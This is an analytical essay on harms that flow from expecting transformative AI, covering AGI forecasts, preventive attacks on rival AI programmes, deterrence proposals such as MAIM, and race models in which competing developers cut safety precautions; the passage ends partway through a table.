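# Harms Caused by Expecting Transformative AI, Whether or Not It Arrives

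## How an expectation can do harm on its own

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the economy and society, some of them within a few years. Companies build data centres, governments write trade rules, and individuals choose careers with that expectation in mind. Some of these actions do damage, in some cases regardless of how the technology develops. Expectation-driven harm is damage that happens because someone acted on a belief about future AI, and that would not have happened without the belief. A small example is a person who stops paying into a pension because they expect AI to make savings pointless soon. A state bombing a rival's data centres to keep it from building a dominant AI would be a very large one.

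Under this definition, a reasonable or even true belief can cause expectation-driven harm, and acting on it may still be the right decision. A town that evacuates because of a volcano warning loses weeks of trade whether or not the volcano erupts, but the mayor may have been right to order the evacuation.

### What people expect, and when

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, a person can expect large effects well before AGI. The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected roughly this. On average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least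 as much as electricity has, while their median date for AGI, if it comes this century, was 2050.

Definitions of AGI differ widely. The institute sets a high bar, requiring a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. OpenAI has described AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to the technology site Futurism. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, would accept any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, as Salvaggio (2025) notes in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. Salvaggio also describes a single interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, used about half a dozen versions of the term.

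The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the word "AGI" is still useful. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley and plan for it, even though they can't say exactly which step took them into it.

Some company heads now say that transformative AI has arrived or is close. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity, the threshold at which AI surpasses humans, had arrived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis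 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* in October with "AGI 2027", without defining the term. Lee asks how anyone will be able to grade that prediction a year from now (*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, 2026).

Independent forecasters mostly give later dates, with wide ranges around them. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading voice for short timelines (the belief that transformative AI will arrive within a few years). Ord's essay gives his median as 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of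 remote work. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, they put a 25% chance on it happening before 2039 and a 75% chance on it happening before 2065. Overall, that is roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

Much of this spread is within individual forecasts. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. Ord argues that everyone should spread their probability over many possible dates, and that naming a single year is misleading because most listeners hear "2030" as "between 2029 and 2031". People act on the named year, however accurate such forecasts have been in the past.

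Current AI systems are capable enough that predictions that transformative AI will arrive soon are hard to dismiss. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had not expected that level until around the end of the year. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

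### The test, and what arrival changes

Whether a harm is expectation-driven depends on what would have happened if the actor had not held the belief and everything else had stayed the same, including the AI systems on sale, the actor's rivals and the price of credit. Suppose a firm closes its trainee programme because its directors expect AI to do all junior work by 2029. If they would have closed it anyway to save money, the belief did no harm. If they would have closed it two years later, the harm is the loss to people who would have joined the programme in those two years.

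An expectation of transformative AI is usually a probability. Ord puts the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, and a person with that view may reasonably prepare for it. How high the chance must be to justify preparing depends on how much harm would come from preparing if it doesn't arrive and from not preparing if it does.

Whether the actor acts, and whether the AI comes, are separate matters, which makes four combinations:

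| | Transformative AI arrives about when expected | It does not arrive, or arrives much later |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor acts on the belief** | Preparation may pay off; the side effects of the action remain | False alarm: costly action for an event that does not come |
| **The actor does not act** | Complacency: no preparation for an event that does come | Neither kind of loss |

The harm an expectation does can depend on when transformative AI arrives, as well as whether it does. An action that makes sense if AI arrives in 2028 may do damage by 2035. Ord's example is the American controls on exports of advanced chips to China. They may slow Chinese AI for some years, but they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had thirteen years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls but had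 shorter timelines in mind. Ord says only that the controls may backfire. If they do, the harm will have come from expecting AI too soon, even if it arrives later.

The other complication is that acting on the expectation can change the outcome. If an attack stopped a rival's AI, that AI would not exist, and outside observers could not tell this from a false alarm.

Harms also differ in how much they depend on whether transformative AI arrives. Failing to save for a pension hurts people mainly if the economy carries on as before. If AI makes everyone rich, the missing savings hardly matter, though they matter a great deal if it enriches only the owners of AI companies. A war over AI kills people whether or not the technology arrives. Weak safeguards are more dangerous if it does arrive. A laboratory that cuts corners on security because it thinks a rival is close behind may lose some files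 if its models never amount to much, but may lose control of something dangerous if they become powerful.

A little notation makes the consequence plain. Let *p* be the probability that transformative AI arrives in the period that matters, *h*₁ the damage an action does if it arrives, and *h*₀ the damage if it does not. The expected damage is then

*p* · *h*₁ + (1 − *p*) · *h*₀.

The skipped pension does almost no harm if transformative AI arrives, so the expected damage shrinks as the probability of arrival, *p*, rises. The weak safeguards do much more harm if it arrives, so their expected damage grows with *p*. The war does about the same harm either way, so its expected damage doesn't depend on *p*. Sceptics about AI therefore have most reason to worry about the pensions and believers about the safeguards, while both should worry equally about the war. Even someone convinced that transformative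 AI will arrive can't dismiss the whole subject for that reason, because its arrival would make some of these harms worse.

### Three routes from belief to harm

The simplest way an expectation can do harm is by changing what the person who holds it does. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close for a book to matter. He wrote it, and it brought people into the field. He later held off writing another book for the same reason. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, because a book needs about five years to have its effect and his own estimates imply a four in five chance of having that long. The harm is modest, since it amounts to a book he did not start, but the link from belief to action is unusually clear because Ord himself reports both what he believed and what he would otherwise have done.

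People also act on what they think others believe. A government whose own advisers expect AGI around 2050 might still put its forces on alert if it thought a rival's leaders expected AGI in 2028 and planned to exploit it. Applying the test here means removing the government's belief about its rival, since it already thinks AGI is far off. Such beliefs are easily mistaken. When *AI 2027* appeared, many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction, though Ord says its authors meant it as an illustration and the year was no longer Kokotajlo's median. Anyone relying on the headlines would have thought the authors were more certain than they were and expected AGI sooner than they did.

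Some beliefs help bring about what they predict. Salvaggio points out that investment in AI companies depends heavily on the promise of AGI. Investors who believe the promise fund more computing power. OpenAI, for example, built Astra with more than 100,000 specialised chips at its site in Texas. More computing power makes better models, which make the promise more believable. If this feedback loop is strong, AGI will come sooner than it would have if people had doubted it, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. Neither Salvaggio's article nor the size of the Texas site shows how strong the loop is, because investors would have paid for some of those chips anyway to serve today's customers.

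An expectation can also prevent what it predicts. Altman now says governments will need to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and in September he said OpenAI was already slowing parts of its development. If fear of a fast arrival leads to effective limits, transformative AI will arrive slowly, and the people who raised the alarm will seem to have been wrong.

### Why attribution is hard

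A company that orders a data centre may expect AGI by 2029. It may also have customers waiting for the models it sells now, a competitor that has just ordered a bigger data centre, and a bank offering cheap credit. Any of these could lead to the same order, so an observer can't tell the reason from the building alone.

Removing one cause at a time to see whether the outcome changes can mislead when several causes are each sufficient. If a belief in AGI and demand from customers would each lead a company to build, removing either one alone would not stop it, so the test implies that neither had any effect. Asking how the company would have built, as well as whether it would have, avoids this problem. The belief may have doubled the size of the order, brought it forward by two years, or led the company to borrow where it would have paid from profits. The harm from those differences is usually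 the only part that can fairly be attributed to the belief.

It is harder in 2026 than it was a few years ago to rule out AI's present abilities as the cause of a harm attributed to expectations. A manager who replaces staff with AI may be responding to what the software did last month. At Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that they were now in the "AGI era". Statements like this make it difficult, even for the manager, to tell a response to present AI from a bet on future AI.

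People's public statements are weak evidence of what they believe. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Futurism observed that the claim suited the company's need for more money and computing power. The term also once had contractual significance in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. When asked in September whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer had that significance and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reads this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. None of this shows that Altman or Brockman is insincere. People often believe what it is in their interest to believe, and Altman's call for limits conflicts with his company's interest in selling ever stronger models, though limits would also bind its competitors. Even if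 they were insincere, their claims could still do harm, because a minister who believes an executive's exaggeration may act on it.

Salvaggio's article documents what officials and executives say about AGI, but it does not identify a decision that officials would have made differently had they expected less from it. He contrasts policymakers' enthusiasm for AGI with a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. The survey concerned only that method, set no date, and is from early 2025, several generations of models ago.

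Better evidence would have to separate the effect of the belief from the effects of other factors that usually accompany it. Records made at the time of a decision, such as minutes or internal forecasts, are stronger evidence than reasons given afterwards, particularly if they show that the actor considered when transformative AI might arrive. Comparisons between people help when they differ in their timelines and in little else, such as two employees on the same pay at the same firm, one of whom expects transformative AI sooner and has stopped saving. An experiment that gives a forecast to randomly chosen participants and observes what they do comes closest to a direct test, but researchers can't run one on some important decisions, such as a cabinet's decision whether to go to war.

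Timing can also help show whether people are reacting to forecasts or to the technology itself, because forecasts sometimes move while the technology goes on improving. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that over the following months he moved a related median earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast was for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. AI models improved throughout. An investor or official who slowed down as the forecasts lengthened and sped up again as they shortened was probably following the forecasts. One who sped up steadily may only have been responding to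 better models.

The clearest signs that a belief in AGI is influencing people are acts that make sense only if the belief is true. For example, someone who empties a retirement account at forty, with no debts to pay and no product to sell, has few reasons to do so other than expecting AGI. Building a data centre is weaker evidence because a company can profit from one without AGI.

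## Attacks meant to stop a rival's AI

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to counter a strike that the attacker thinks is about to happen. Governments have often considered preventive attacks on nuclear programmes and have sometimes carried them out, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. A state could treat a rival's AI programme the same way. Because no state has openly done so, the evidence has to come from theory, the history of other weapons and exercises in which people play out a crisis.

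### Why a state might strike early

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that roughly agree on how a war between them would end could both do better by settling for something close to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A bargain can fail because a side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's terms. A country that expects to have AGI in three years can promise to leave its neighbours alone when it does, but the neighbours know that nobody will be able to hold it to that promise.

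Robert Powell, another political scientist, later argued that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough. Suppose that states A and B divide benefits worth 100 a year for five years, and that B will have a decisive AI system from the second year on. If they fight now, A wins with a probability of 0.7. The winner takes all five years' benefits, and A loses 10 from the fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 500 − 10 = 340 to A. If A keeps the peace instead, B can give it at most the full 100 this year. From next year A's chance of winning a war drops to 0.2, so fighting then would be worth only 0.2 × 400 − 10 = 70 to A, and B has no reason to offer more than that for the remaining four years. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 70 = 170 to A, half of what fighting now is worth.

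A small shift leaves room for a bargain. If B's AI lowered A's chance of winning only from 0.7 to 0.65, peace could be worth as much to A as 100 + 0.65 × 400 − 10 = 350, slightly more than war. Spreading a large shift over many years also helps, because B can make up for each year's loss with a new concession. People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly and put its owner in charge of everyone else expect a shift too large for any concession to offset.

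The declining state may also believe it will soon lose its chance to act. Some German leaders argued for war in 1914 because they expected that within a few years Russia would be too strong to beat. A government might reason the same way about a rival whose data centres are still few and easy to hit.

### When an attack looks worthwhile

A rough condition sums up the choice. Let *q* be the chance that the rival gets decisive AI, *s* the chance that an attack stops it, *D* the loss that stopping it would avoid, and *C* the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile to a state's leaders when

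*q* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

If *s* is 0.5, *D* is 100 and *C* is 20, the threshold for *q* is 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100) = 0.4. Leaders who put the rival's chance at 50% expect an attack to save 25, which is more than *C*, while leaders who put it at 30% expect to save only 15 and hold back.

Leaders act on their own estimate of the chance, which may be wrong. If they put *q* at 50% when the evidence supports only 5%, they expect a net gain of 5 from attacking. At 5%, the attack prevents an expected loss of 2.5 but causes a loss of 20, for a net loss of 17.5, not counting the harm to the other country. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely in the belief that it had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

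The other three quantities are also guesses, and revising one of them can matter as much as a new forecast of AGI. If leaders come to think the loss *D* would be 200, the threshold for *q* falls to 0.2. If the rival spreads its computers over so many sites that *s* drops to 0.2, an attack isn't worthwhile even if the rival is certain to succeed, because the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 20, which equals *C*. If the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, *C* may be so large that no forecast would make an attack worthwhile.

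The condition compares attacking with doing nothing, but leaders can also wait and learn more. Take *q* as 0.5 and the other numbers as before, so that attacking now has an expected net gain of 5. Suppose that in a year's time A's spies will know for certain whether the rival's programme is going to succeed. If an attack would still have a 50% chance of working, waiting is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 100 − 20) = 15, because A would attack only if the programme was going to succeed. But suppose the rival is moving its data centres underground, so that an attack in a year's time would have a 25% chance of working. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (0.25 × 100 − 20) = 2.5, and A expects to gain more by attacking at once, even though it sees only a 50% chance that the programme will succeed.

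### How likely such a war is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply preventive-war theory to AGI, which they define much as above. They wrote the paper for RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the US government on defence. They ask how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, and leave aside whether AGI will arrive.

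A later version of the paper is titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes its four main variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). They are the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is. Conflict here includes the rival making extreme demands once it is stronger, even without using force.

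The first three variables correspond closely to the terms of the condition above. The fourth affects *D*, the loss avoided. Britain may dislike falling behind the United States in AI, but it has less reason than China to think that American AGI would threaten its survival. It would therefore lose less if the United States built AGI first.

In the passage that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, as most technologies have, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

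Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

One possible explanation for the second finding, which fits the paper's variables, is that the state with the monopoly is better placed to attack, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. The leading state faces less uncertainty because it knows that AGI works and has seen what it can do. It may also have used AGI to build better cyberweapons or defences, which would make an attack cheaper and more likely to succeed. A state that is behind would have to attack a more advanced opponent while guessing how close that opponent was to AGI, and it might be able to catch up by copying instead. If the finding is right, the United States is at least as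 plausible an attacker as China, because American companies currently build the most capable models.

Burdette and Demelash reasoned through scenarios and judged that war is unlikely, but they gave no probability. Even a very small probability would matter, because a 1% chance of a war that kills ten million people amounts, on average, to 100,000 deaths.

### What leaders believe

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the AI race would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and deterrence failed, meaning that leaders decided an attack was a good idea despite the risks. Both conditions depend on what leaders expect from AGI, which he thinks matters more for stability than how fast the technology is really advancing. He sees no clear reason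 why deterrence should work less well in disputes over AI than in others, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

A leader who believed AGI's keenest advocates would have a lot to fear from a rival that got it first. Mueller lists four powers that such advocates have claimed for it:

- military and cyber weapons that other states could not resist
- defences that would work even against a large nuclear strike
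- economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of power in the world
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system

Leaders have misjudged advantages of this sort before. Lecture notes on the causes of war from MIT OpenCourseWare describe real advantages in striking first as "very rare", and the illusion of them as common and the cause of a lot of trouble. The notes concern attacking first rather than inventing something first, so they offer only a parallel. But overestimating either advantage makes waiting look more dangerous than it is.

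*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise about how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The belief may not have caused the preference, because it was not randomly assigned, and people who generally favour forceful action might also be more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage. An aggressive response also does not necessarily mean an attack.

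American politicians often talk as though everything depended on being first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to expect a war. If superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give the United States a decisive military advantage, and if states put their own survival first, then China has good reason to act before the United States builds it. An American official who believes this advantage justifies a national emergency programme cannot consistently expect China to let the United States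 gain it unopposed.

China may not see enough reason to attack American AI laboratories. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never do so. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. If that is their plan, bombing the laboratories they hope to copy would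 undermine it.

IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely and doubts that American security can prevent it, so Beijing could learn of a breakthrough and revise its views quickly. It might also misjudge how the two countries compare. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments looking at the same evidence may disagree about which of them is ahead, and both may think they would win a war.

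CNAS considers the choices that Washington and Beijing would face in four phases: while both are pursuing AGI, when one is about to develop it, when only one has it, and when both do. It recommends that US policymakers run an exercise to work out "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from developing AGI. Press accounts of the proposal mentioned military strikes on Chinese data centres, but the recommendation specifies no means of intervening, and those who run the exercise could conclude that nothing would work. CNAS also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would make an attack less necessary.

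The same study rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring dominance. AGI's owner would still have to find valuable tasks that it could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turn the results into wealth and power. American planners who accept this have less reason to attack. But a Chinese official who hears about the exercise may not know about these qualifications and may mistake it for an attack plan. CNAS also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI, and American and Chinese leaders agreed in May 2026 to set one up.

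### Sabotage as a deterrent

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They called their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will start a nuclear war if both would be destroyed in it. Under MAIM, a state would not make an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from a secret cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. They think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the position the major AI powers are in.

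MAIM requires each side to believe that the other would find an attack worthwhile. Sabotage therefore has to keep a fairly low *C* and a good chance of success, which also makes mistakes more likely. If *C* is 20 for an air strike and 5 for a cyberattack, and both are equally likely to work, choosing the cyberattack lowers the threshold for *q* from 0.4 to 0.1. Leaders might then sabotage a project that they think will probably fail. The victim might respond with something worse, in which case the attacker would have underestimated *C*.

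*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, raises more practical objections. It argues that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

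Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a saboteur needs to ruin only the leading project, not every site in the country. This is a fair answer where one project is far ahead and depends on a few large data centres. It is weaker for the United States, where several companies are nearly tied for the lead. Sabotage would also be more likely to delay a rival's AI than to prevent it, though a delay might still be worth having if the two sides used it to negotiate.

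The threat of retaliation may not prevent sabotage either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy the leader's more advanced one. To deter this, the leader would have to threaten more than equal retaliation, and it might not be willing to follow through. Secret attacks are even harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Attacks small enough to hide will usually do less damage, which limits their appeal, but they can still escalate into a large war.

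### Whether AGI would cancel nuclear deterrence

Much of the case for attacking depends on the idea that a state without AGI would be at the mercy of one that had it. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, disputes this in his chapter on the AGI race. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. The United States, for all its wealth and military strength, hasn't forced it to give those weapons up. A rival with AGI might be richer and better armed than any state today, but it would still take a terrible risk by invading a country that could destroy several of its cities.

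To remove that risk, AGI would have to enable an attacker either to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch or to stop practically all of them afterwards. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance, so even a very intelligent system could not reliably estimate the plan's chance of success. The defender could make the strike harder by using decoys or moving its launchers at random.

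Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder to achieve than a successful first strike. The other side could add missiles, use ones that change course unpredictably, or do without missiles by smuggling bombs into the country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia has already worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

If Fearon is right, *D* is much smaller for a nuclear-armed state than leaders may think, and attacking another nuclear-armed state remains very dangerous. He concludes that the possibility of China getting AGI first justifies neither attacks to stop it nor an intensive arms race. He is more worried about terrorists using AI to make weapons.

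Fearon's argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't cover every loss a nuclear state might care about. He accepts that AGI could help a state take territory that its opponent values less than its own survival. For instance, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a state with far better cyber abilities could gain a large advantage in conventional war, at least for a while, though he says he doesn't know whether that is realistic. It looks more realistic now than when he wrote, given the hacking abilities of systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Nuclear forces with no outside connection remain much harder to hack.

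For the argument about submarines to prevent an attack, leaders also have to believe it. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also doubts that AGI would bring decisive victories, and concludes that preventive conflict should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers share those doubts. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and that if AGI raises the risk of nuclear war, it will more likely do so by making each side fear the other during a crisis that began over something else.

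### Whether faster progress is steadier

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the volume, argues that faster AI development would shorten the most dangerous period, which is the one before AGI arrives. This is almost the opposite of the view that slower progress is safer because sudden shifts in power cause wars. In her account, great powers are dangerous to each other because they are uncertain about what the other side can do and how it will react. That uncertainty is greatest before AGI, when everyone knows that something is coming but no one can tell how far the others have got. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once AGI exists, she argues, governments could use it to work out how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and so avoid misreading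 one another.

Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed. She assumes governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, computing power in use and similar signs. She admits this is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that conceals it. She also assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so "faster" in her chapter may still mean slower than many AI companies now expect.

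Speed affects several terms of the condition. It leaves less time for wrong guesses about *q* to cause trouble, but it also makes the shift in power steeper, which Burdette and Demelash say makes an attack more likely. It also gives a worried government less time to wait for better intelligence before it loses the chance to act. Openness has mixed effects too. It would calm leaders who overestimate a rival, but leaders who learn that the rival is a few months from AGI may become more willing to attack. Kreps expects AGI to help manage crises, but that help would come too late for a decision about whether to let a rival build it.

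Kreps's argument about secrecy is stronger. A long race in which governments hide their progress combines the uncertainty she fears with the sharp shift that worries Burdette and Demelash. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous because it encourages shortcuts on safety.

### Making an attack less attractive

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan for surviving the transition to AGI, however fast it comes and whatever course it takes. They reject an all-out race for AGI as a serious danger to American security. They would have the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They took inspiration from the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry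 more stable.

The two parts of the strategy would give China and the United States less reason to attack each other. A more resilient American industry lowers *s* for a Chinese attacker, while good counters to Chinese AI weapons lower *D* for the United States. The RAND paper that Clark quotes describes one form of resilience as "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no single site is essential.

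Rideout and MAIM conflict, because MAIM relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage, and making data centres harder to destroy weakens it. Mueller discusses the suggestion by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that a country might deliberately leave its AI infrastructure exposed to reassure its rivals. He notes that this would be difficult for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs to private companies. Mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons has lasted mainly because defending against them is so hard, and few governments have willingly chosen to be vulnerable.

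Protecting data centres can itself prompt an attack, as the earlier example of waiting a year illustrates. Hardening them takes time, and a rival that sees the work under way may decide to strike before it is finished. The risk is smaller if the protection is cheap and quick, such as better cyber security or spare capacity in allied countries, than if it requires years of visible construction. Better ways of tracing attacks add little to this risk, and Mueller considers them clearly worth having.

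A state can also try to give its rivals less to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might show that it will not build systems that would let it easily overpower other countries. The paper argues only that this option deserves consideration, not that it is the best one. Rivals would not have to trust the United States completely, only enough that war no longer looks preferable. With the earlier figures, if reassurance lowered the loss that a rival expects from 100 to 75, the threshold for *q* would rise from 0.4 to about 0.53. Leaders who put the chance of American success at 50% would then choose not to attack.

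Mueller is cautious about how much such gestures can achieve. Reputations change slowly, and a government that already distrusts the United States will notice whatever confirms its suspicions. Peaceful promises also face the same commitment problem, since a state can abandon them once it is strong. He thinks rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. They can still matter, because a government compares an attack with what it expects if it does nothing. Japan went to war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was hopeless, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders reaching a similar conclusion if they were about to lose decisively.

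In the United States, much of this depends on companies. Spreading computers over more sites and keeping spare capacity cost money and may slow a company's progress, so a firm that expects AGI to be worth trillions has a strong reason to refuse. Mueller expects private firms to resist such measures unless someone convinces them of the need. Foreign governments also hear what these firms tell investors about AGI.

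## Safety and security shortcuts taken to win a race

An AI company that expects the first builder of AGI to gain a lasting advantage has a reason to skip precautions that slow it down, and a government that fears a rival state will build AGI first has a reason to allow this. The race can do harm even if nobody attacks anyone, such as when testers get a week instead of the months they used to get, or when a company drops a promise to pause. How many precautions companies and governments are willing to give up depends on their beliefs, which can be wrong, about the value of winning and what their rivals are doing.

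### How a race wears down precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, every team suffers a disaster.

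A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. People who expect AGI to put its owner in charge of everyone else will have a high *e*. The variable *μ* is the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, so people who think cutting corners saves a lot of time by comparison are in effect assuming a low *μ*.

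Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In one case, there are two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, and neither team knows any capability, even its own. If both take complete precautions, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.98, its chance of winning rises to about 0.51, but its AI has only a 0.98 chance of working, so its expected payoff falls to about 0.4998. Both teams therefore stay at complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

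If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice is to set its safety level at half its capability. Weaker teams take more risk because they would probably lose otherwise. The more capable team still wins. With two teams, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

When both teams know both capabilities and *e* = 1, the trailing team would give up nearly all its precautions for a chance of winning, because no outcome is worse for it than losing. The leader has to stay ahead of a rival with no precautions, so its level of safety can't exceed its lead. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Had it known only its own capability, it would have chosen 0.75, for a 25% chance. A leader more than 1 ahead can take complete precautions, so knowing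 both capabilities lowers the risk in lopsided races but raises it in close ones. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is 42%.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
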